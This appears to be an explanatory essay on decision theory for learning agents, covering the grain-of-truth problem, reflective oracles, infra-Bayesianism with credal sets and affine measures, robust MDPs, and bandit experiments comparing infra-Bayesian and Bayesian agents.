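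If the agent had a correct hypothesis about her and trusted it, it would know her next move and match it. But she always plays the opposite of the agent's move, so no deterministic agent can both predict her and act on the prediction. This is a diagonal argument, which logicians use to construct an object that differs from every entry on a list.

The agent's limited computing power leads to the same problem. Suppose it has 1,000 hypotheses and takes a second to run each one. It then needs at least 1,000 seconds per move. An opponent who simulates the agent needs at least as long, so no one-second hypothesis can reproduce her calculation. If the agent adds a slower hypothesis to describe her, it takes longer to move, and she takes longer to simulate it.

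The argument shows only that such an opponent may lie outside the agent's hypotheses. If the agent shows heads in every round whatever happens, the opponent always shows tails, and a very simple hypothesis predicts that. The problem arises when the agent uses this prediction to choose what to show.

A Bayesian agent without the right hypothesis can stay wrong forever. Suppose it considers only two hypotheses, that the opponent shows heads 60% of the time or 40% of the time, and starts with equal confidence in each. With no reason to prefer either side, the agent shows heads, and the opponent shows tails. The agent now gives the 40% hypothesis a probability of 0.6, expects tails with probability 0.52, and shows tails. The opponent shows heads, which returns the agent to its starting beliefs. The agent loses every round, even though it always expects at least a 50% chance of winning. More data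 cannot help, because neither hypothesis allows for an opponent who responds to the agent.

The AI alignment researcher Vanessa Kosoy explains the general problem in a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP. An agent has to work with all its hypotheses, so it is more complex than any of them and cannot be one of them. Its hypotheses therefore also exclude any environment that can predict the agent. She says Bayesian agents dogmatically believe that the world is computationally simple, because they assign zero probability to every other possibility. *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment* calls an environment "non-realizable" if an agent does not or cannot consider it possible when learning starts.

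### The grain-of-truth problem

A player who randomises can avoid losing to an opponent who knows only its probabilities. But when two players are both learning, each also needs hypotheses that include the other. Suppose every player in an infinitely repeated game gives some positive prior probability to the strategies the others are really using (a "grain of truth" in its beliefs) and plays a best response to those beliefs. Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer showed in 1993 that the players then converge to an approximate Nash equilibrium, in which nobody could gain more than a tiny amount by changing strategy.

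Applying the theorem requires a class of policies that also contains the best responses to beliefs about that class. *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) describes a small one for the repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by defecting in each round, but both do better if both cooperate. Each policy in the class cooperates until a set round, or until the other player defects, and then defects forever. One of the policies never defects first. A player who believes the other is using a policy from this class does best by cooperating until a defection seems close enough and defecting from then on, which is also a policy in the class.

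Adding one more policy, tit-for-tat, breaks the property. Tit-for-tat starts by cooperating and then copies the other player's last move. A player who may be facing it can have a reason to cooperate after a round of mutual defection, to restore cooperation. No policy in the original class does this, and tit-for-tat returns to cooperation only after the other player does. In that case, the best response is outside the enlarged class.

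Several impossibility results, by John Nachbar and by Dean Foster and Peyton Young, each identify desirable properties that a class with a grain of truth cannot have all at once. Matching pennies shows the source of the difficulty. If two deterministic players both learned to predict each other, both would win every round, which the rules do not allow.

### What reflective oracles solve

Leike and colleagues avoid the diagonal argument with a reflective oracle, a hypothetical device that answers questions about programs, including programs that use the oracle. Each question is whether a given program outputs 1 with a probability greater than a given number p. The oracle must answer yes if the probability is greater than p and no if it is smaller. If the probability equals p, the oracle may answer at random.

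A program can ask the oracle whether the program itself is more likely to output 1 than 0, then output 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no. Let q be the probability that the oracle answers yes, so that the program outputs 1 with probability 1 − q. If q were below 1/2, the program would be more likely to output 1, so the oracle would always have to answer yes, making q equal to 1. If q were above 1/2, the oracle would always have to answer no, making q equal to 0. The only consistent value is 1/2, so the oracle answers yes or no with equal probability, and the program outputs 1 half the time.

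The class of environments that a program with access to this oracle could produce includes every computable environment. It also includes environments containing Bayesian agents who average over the whole class, so an agent can have hypotheses about opponents as powerful as itself. These agents can play mixed equilibria even though Bayesian reasoning does not require them to randomise. When two actions look equally good to an agent, it uses the oracle's answer, which may be random, to choose between them.

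In *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2025) note that the 2016 paper did not fully state or prove a solution to Kalai and Lehrer's original problem, and they supply one. Leike and Taylor worked on both papers. The new proof covers Bayesian players who know the rules of the repeated game they are playing.

If the players do not know the game, a grain of truth is not enough to ensure that they approach an equilibrium. Leike and colleagues describe two Bayesian agents playing matching pennies without knowing it. The first repeats heads, heads, tails, and the second always shows heads, so the first wins two rounds in three. Both could do better, but each has a prior under which any departure from its habit will very probably bring zero reward forever, so neither experiments. Agents that use Thompson sampling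 do not get stuck this way. They draw one hypothesis at random, weighted by its current probability, and act for a while as if it were true. They therefore explore enough to learn, and Leike and colleagues prove that they approach an equilibrium even in an unknown game.

No real agent can have a reflective oracle, because no program can compute one exactly. A program can compute approximations that converge to one, but it cannot determine how close they are. This may explain why Wyeth and colleagues call the grain-of-truth problem solved while Kosoy and Pathak (2026), in *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits*, say it remains open. They want a "general and natural" class of strategies whose learner belongs to the class. An agent with an ordinary computer still faces opponents too complex for its hypotheses to describe.

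### Hypotheses that leave things open

In 2020, *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence*, by Kosoy and Alexander Appel (writing as Vanessa and Diffractor), proposed a different approach called infra-Bayesianism. The agent does not need a complete description of the environment, because its hypotheses can specify some features and leave the rest open.

For example, suppose the agent observes an endless sequence of bits. One hypothesis might be that every second bit is 0, with no claim about the others. The agent has Knightian uncertainty about those bits, meaning that it assigns them no probabilities. The hypothesis could be true even if another program produced them by a calculation far too hard for the agent to do.

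In the simplest version of the theory, a hypothesis is a credal set, which is a closed and convex set of probability distributions. (Convex means that any weighted average of two distributions in the set is also in it.) For a single coin, a credal set is an interval, such as a probability of heads between 0.3 and 0.45. For the sequence of bits, the credal set contains all distributions under which every second bit is 0.

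An opponent could exploit an agent that averaged over the set, as a Bayesian might suggest. The average is a single distribution, which assigns a definite probability to every event. If it treated the unspecified bits as fair coin tosses, the agent would accept any bet on them at slightly better than even odds, and an opponent who controlled those bits could win every time.

The infra-Bayesian agent instead evaluates each policy by its lower expectation, which is the smallest expected reward that any distribution in the set gives it:

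lower expectation of f = min over μ in the set of E_μ[f],

where f is the total reward. It chooses the policy with the highest lower expectation. In rock-paper-scissors against an opponent about whom it knows nothing, this is the maximin policy, uniform play. An agent that knows more has a smaller set, and usually a better guarantee.

### Keeping the value of branches that did not happen

The agent also needs a way to update a set of distributions after an observation. The obvious method, updating every distribution in the set by Bayes' rule and then taking the worst case again, can make the agent abandon its own best plan, as Diffractor and Vanessa show with a small example.

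An agent sees the result of a fair coin flip, then says "heads" or "tails". It could be in either of two environments and has no probabilities for them. In COPY, it earns 1 for naming the side that came up and 0 otherwise. In REVERSE HEADS, it earns 0.5 whatever it says if the coin shows tails, but if the coin shows heads, it earns 1 for saying "tails" and 0 for saying "heads".

When the coin shows tails, the agent should say "tails", which raises its reward in COPY and doesn't lower it in REVERSE HEADS. If it also says "tails" on heads, it averages 0.5 in COPY and 0.75 in REVERSE HEADS. If it instead says "heads" on heads, it averages 1 in COPY and 0.25 in REVERSE HEADS. The deterministic plan with the best worst case is therefore to say "tails" every time, which averages at least 0.5.

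Once the coin shows heads, saying "heads" earns 1 in COPY and 0 in REVERSE HEADS, while saying "tails" earns 0 in COPY and 1 in REVERSE HEADS. Both actions have a worst case of 0, so an agent that considers only future reward is indifferent between them and may depart from the plan. It ignores that the tails branch would have been worth more in one environment than in the other. Adding that value back gives the following totals.

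| Environment | From the tails branch | Total if it says "heads" | Total if it says "tails" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| COPY | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| REVERSE HEADS | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| Worst case | | 0.25 | 0.5 |

The agent says "tails", as planned. The same method also matters if the agent can randomise. The best plan is then to say "tails" three-quarters of the time after heads, which guarantees 0.625. An agent that ignored the tails branch would instead choose its answer with a fair coin, which guarantees only 0.5.

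To keep this information, infra-Bayesianism replaces each probability distribution μ with an affine measure, which evaluates a reward function f as

λ · E_μ[f] + b.

The offset b holds the value from branches that the agent's observations have ruled out. The scale λ starts at 1 and shrinks as observations accumulate, fastest in environments where those observations were unlikely. In the example, λ becomes 0.5 in both environments, and b becomes 0.5 in COPY and 0.25 in REVERSE HEADS. The agent then rescales the whole set, which doesn't change its choices. If the set contains only one measure, b adds the same amount to every option and the update reduces to Bayes' rule.

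Ruled-out branches can matter even more when there is a predictor. In a puzzle that Kosoy describes, a predictor tosses a fair coin. On heads, he asks the agent for $100. On tails, he gives it $1,000,000, but only if he predicts that it would have paid on heads. A policy of paying is worth $499,950 on average. An agent that ignores the tails branch once it sees heads will refuse to pay, so it never gets the $1,000,000 on tails.

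### How a worst case can represent a predictor

In a credal set for Newcomb's problem, the opaque box could be full or empty. If the agent planned for the worst case, it would assume the box was empty and take both boxes. The set leaves out the link between the box's contents and the agent's policy.

Diffractor and Vanessa restore the link with what they call the Nirvana trick. Each environment in the set contains a fixed prediction of the agent's policy. If the agent ever acts differently from the prediction, it receives an infinite reward. Since the agent plans for the worst environment, it disregards every environment with a wrong prediction. The table uses the earlier payoffs of 10 for a full opaque box and 5 for the transparent one.

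| Policy | Box full, one-boxing predicted | Box empty, two-boxing predicted | Worst case |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One-box, without the trick | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Two-box, without the trick | 15 | 5 | 5 |
| One-box, with the trick | 10 | infinite | 10 |
| Two-box, with the trick | infinite | 5 | 5 |

With the trick, the agent one-boxes. The infinite rewards only remove inconsistent environments from the calculation, so the agent does not have to believe in them.

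The trick fails if the agent randomises, because a mixed policy has some chance of departing from any fixed prediction and so has infinite expected reward in every environment. Diffractor and Vanessa therefore use only deterministic policies and treat a random number generator as part of the environment. The agent decides when to use the generator, and its hypotheses can allow for one that is biased, broken or readable by an opponent. This suits Death in Damascus, where a coin toss helps only if Death cannot foresee the result.

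### Robust Markov decision processes

Planning for the worst case is older than infra-Bayesianism. In a robust MDP, the agent knows only a set that contains the true transition probabilities and rewards, and it looks for the policy that does best in the worst case within that set. Work by Garud Iyengar, and by Arnab Nilim and Laurent El Ghaoui, established the theory in 2005. For example, a warehouse robot might know that a wheel slips between 1% and 5% of the time, and plan for 5% wherever slipping would lower its reward.

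Aryal and colleagues point out that the uncertainty in a robust MDP is typically about a fixed environment. The slipping rate, for example, is unknown but does not depend on the robot's policy. If a robust MDP for Newcomb's problem allowed the opaque box to be either full or empty, the agent would two-box, for the reason shown in the first two rows of the table above.

The standard theory also takes the worst case separately for each state and action, which lets the agent plan with a version of Bellman's equation. In rock-paper-scissors, this assigns −1 to each throw, so every mixture is also worth −1. The agent has no reason to randomise, because the calculation lets the opponent see each throw before responding. If the agent instead takes a lower expectation over the opponent's strategies, the opponent must choose one strategy against the whole policy, and uniform play is worth 0.

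### A working infra-Bayesian agent

Aryal and colleagues built what they describe as the first proof-of-concept implementation for reinforcement learning, limited to problems with one state and finitely many outcomes. A set of affine measures is usually infinite, but the worst case always occurs at one of its corners, so the program stores only those. As a check, they gave the agent a set with a single measure and found that its results were identical to a Bayesian agent's on four ordinary two-armed bandits.

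In the first test of Knightian uncertainty, an unknown mechanism chooses new reward probabilities for two arms at every step. The first arm's probability is always between 0.3 and 0.7, and the second arm's between 0.4 and 0.8. Past rewards don't help predict the next one. The infra-Bayesian agent compares the arms' lowest possible probabilities, 0.3 and 0.4, and always pulls the second arm, which guarantees an average reward of at least 0.4.

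The Bayesian agents in the comparison were each certain of one corner of the allowed region. One that believed the arms' probabilities were 0.7 and 0.4 would pull the first arm and might average only 0.3. But a Bayesian with a uniform prior over the region would expect 0.5 from the first arm and 0.6 from the second, so it would make the same choice as the infra-Bayesian. Aryal and colleagues acknowledge this but argue that the Bayesian has to pick some prior, and the intervals do not determine which.

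Results are reported as regret, the shortfall from the better arm. Always pulling the second arm can give a regret of up to 0.3 per step, if the true probabilities are 0.7 and 0.4, while always pulling the first can give up to 0.5. An agent that aimed to limit regret would mix the two. Pulling the first arm three-eighths of the time would keep its average regret to at most 0.19 per step. The infra-Bayesian agent does not mix them because it maximises its worst-case reward, which pulling the first arm would lower.

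The second test was the version of Newcomb's problem described earlier, in which one-boxing is the better policy once the predictor's accuracy exceeds 0.55. The agent chose the better policy on each side of that threshold, but planning for the worst case contributed little to this result. Aryal and colleagues had told the agent the payoffs and the accuracy, so it had no Knightian uncertainty to guard against. An agent that compared whole policies by their ordinary expected reward would have made the same choices.

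### The trap bandit

The third test shows the benefit and the drawback of planning for the worst case. One of two arms gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.7, the other with probability 0.3, and the agent does not know which is which. The world may also be safe or risky. In a risky world, each pull of the 0.7 arm has a small chance of a 1,000 penalty. The infra-Bayesian agent assigns ordinary probabilities to which arm is the 0.7 arm, but not to whether the world is risky. The Bayesian agents in the table always take the action with the highest expected reward.

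| Worlds that are risky | Agent | Catastrophe rate | Median regret | 95th percentile of regret |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 4% | 9.6 | 144 |
| 99% | Bayesian, expects 99% | 4% | 9.6 | 144 |
| 99% | Bayesian, expects 1% | 65% | 609.6 | 960 |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 0% | 39.6 | 40 |
| 1% | Bayesian, expects 1% | 1.5% | 0.4 | 4.8 |

The Bayesian with the badly wrong prior suffers a catastrophe 65% of the time, against 4% for the infra-Bayesian. Thompson sampling lowers its rate only to 64.5%. But a Bayesian with the right prior does exactly as well as the infra-Bayesian in risky worlds. The experiment therefore shows an advantage over a Bayesian whose prior is about as wrong as it could be.

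A prior much less accurate than 99% would have been enough for the agent to avoid the trap. The regret figures are consistent with runs of 100 rounds and a 1% chance of catastrophe per pull, which lowers the trapped arm's average reward by 10 points per pull in the risky world. If the agent thinks the world is risky with probability w, it expects 0.7 − 10w from the trapped arm and 0.3 from the other, so it avoids the trap as long as w is above 4%.

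In mostly safe worlds, the infra-Bayesian's median regret is 39.6, against 0.4 for the Bayesian. Each pull of the worse arm adds 0.4 to regret, so the infra-Bayesian pulled it about 99 times in 100 and collected around 30 of the 70 points available. It avoided every catastrophe, while the Bayesian had one in 1.5% of runs. At 1,000 points each, those catastrophes reduced the Bayesian's score by about 15 points per run on average, still much less than the infra-Bayesian lost by being cautious.

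### Learning which worst case applies

In the first bandit, the infra-Bayesian agent never changes its choice, even if the first arm gives more reward for a thousand steps. This is reasonable if an adversary may be trying to lure it, but it leaves open whether such an agent can learn anything about a hostile environment. Kosoy and Pathak study the robust bandit, a problem in which it can learn.

In a robust bandit, one of several credal-set hypotheses is true, but the learner does not know which. Each round, the learner picks an arm, an adversary picks any distribution that the true hypothesis allows for that arm, and the learner sees the outcome. The learner's regret is how far its reward falls short of the best guaranteed reward under the true hypothesis. Policy regret is stricter because it compares the learner's reward with what another choice would have earned.

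Suppose that under one hypothesis the first arm yields an average reward of at least 0.6 and the second at least 0.2, and that under the other hypothesis these numbers are reversed. The learner tries the first arm. If its reward averages 0.3, the first hypothesis must be false, and the learner should switch to the second arm, which then guarantees an average of at least 0.6. If the first arm averages 0.7, either hypothesis could be true, because the adversary may be giving more than the minimum. The learner does not need to find out which is true, because it is already getting more than either hypothesis guarantees.

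Kosoy and Pathak's algorithms start from this idea. In a simple version, the learner repeats an arm for a block of rounds, averages the outcomes, and enlarges its estimate of what the adversary can do whenever an average falls outside that estimate. For the next block, it picks the arm with the best worst case under the current estimate. The learner is optimistic about which hypothesis is true, but assumes the adversary will do the worst that hypothesis allows. The regret of this version grows as T^(2/3) over T rounds, and a refined version achieves roughly √T, the best possible rate.

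Their refined learner also runs in polynomial time, but only when rewards and constraints are linear and the sets of arms and outcomes are balls. They prove that several small generalisations are NP-hard, so probably no efficient algorithm exists for them. *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (2025) covers a much wider range of decision problems with credal-set hypotheses, and relates a learner's regret to how much its actions reveal about which hypothesis is true.

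### Whether the worst case is too pessimistic

Critics of infra-Bayesianism usually complain that the worst case can be very far from anything likely to happen. In the trap bandit, caution reduced the agent's reward by more than half in worlds that were almost always safe. If the set of possibilities is wide enough, the rule may stop being useful. For example, an agent with Knightian uncertainty about whether a meteor is about to kill it would consider only what matters if the meteor comes.

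The theory can handle the possibility of a meteor because the agent takes the worst case only within each hypothesis and can still assign ordinary probabilities to the hypotheses themselves. Suppose it gives a 5% probability to a hypothesis under which a meteor may strike, and the worst case under that hypothesis is equally bad whatever the agent does. The hypothesis then lowers the value of every policy by the same amount, so it doesn't affect the choice between them.

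The same method lets an agent take moderate risks. If it gives probability 1/2 to a rock-paper-scissors opponent who always throws scissors and 1/2 to one it knows nothing about, it chooses the same mix of rock and scissors as the earlier agent whose opponent might know its policy.

But this reply brings back part of the problem that infra-Bayesianism was meant to avoid. The trap-bandit agent would have done well in mostly safe worlds if it had put a 99% probability on safety and kept its Knightian uncertainty for the remaining 1%. But in mostly risky worlds, it would then have made the same mistake as the Bayesian with the wrong prior. Someone has to decide which uncertainties to assign probabilities and which to handle by planning for the worst case, because the mathematics does not determine this.

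Much of the apparent pessimism also depends on what the agent knows about the other player. In Conitzer's commitment game, an agent that knows nothing about the follower can guarantee only 1, by always playing U. If its hypothesis allows only followers that play a best response to its policy, it can guarantee 2.49 by playing D 51% of the time. The decision rule is the same in both cases, so the gain comes entirely from the narrower hypothesis.

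The best argument for planning against the worst case is that it gives a guarantee. If the true environment belongs to the agent's set of hypotheses, the agent's expected reward is at least the lower expectation of its policy, whatever produces the parts it cannot model. Averaging over a mistaken prior gives no such guarantee. But a catastrophe that no hypothesis in the set allows for can still happen. A set that is certain to contain the true environment may be too wide to guarantee much, and narrowing it may take nearly as much detailed knowledge as specifying a Bayesian hypothesis.

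Results for learning agents are less developed than the basic theory. *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism*, by a critic of the approach, calls the general guarantees proved so far "pretty weak" but acknowledges that the theory may be progress toward better ones. The robust bandit results are stronger but apply to a narrow class of problems. Aryal and colleagues report that their agent's regret still grows in proportion to the number of rounds, and they leave problems with many states or large sets of hypotheses to later work.
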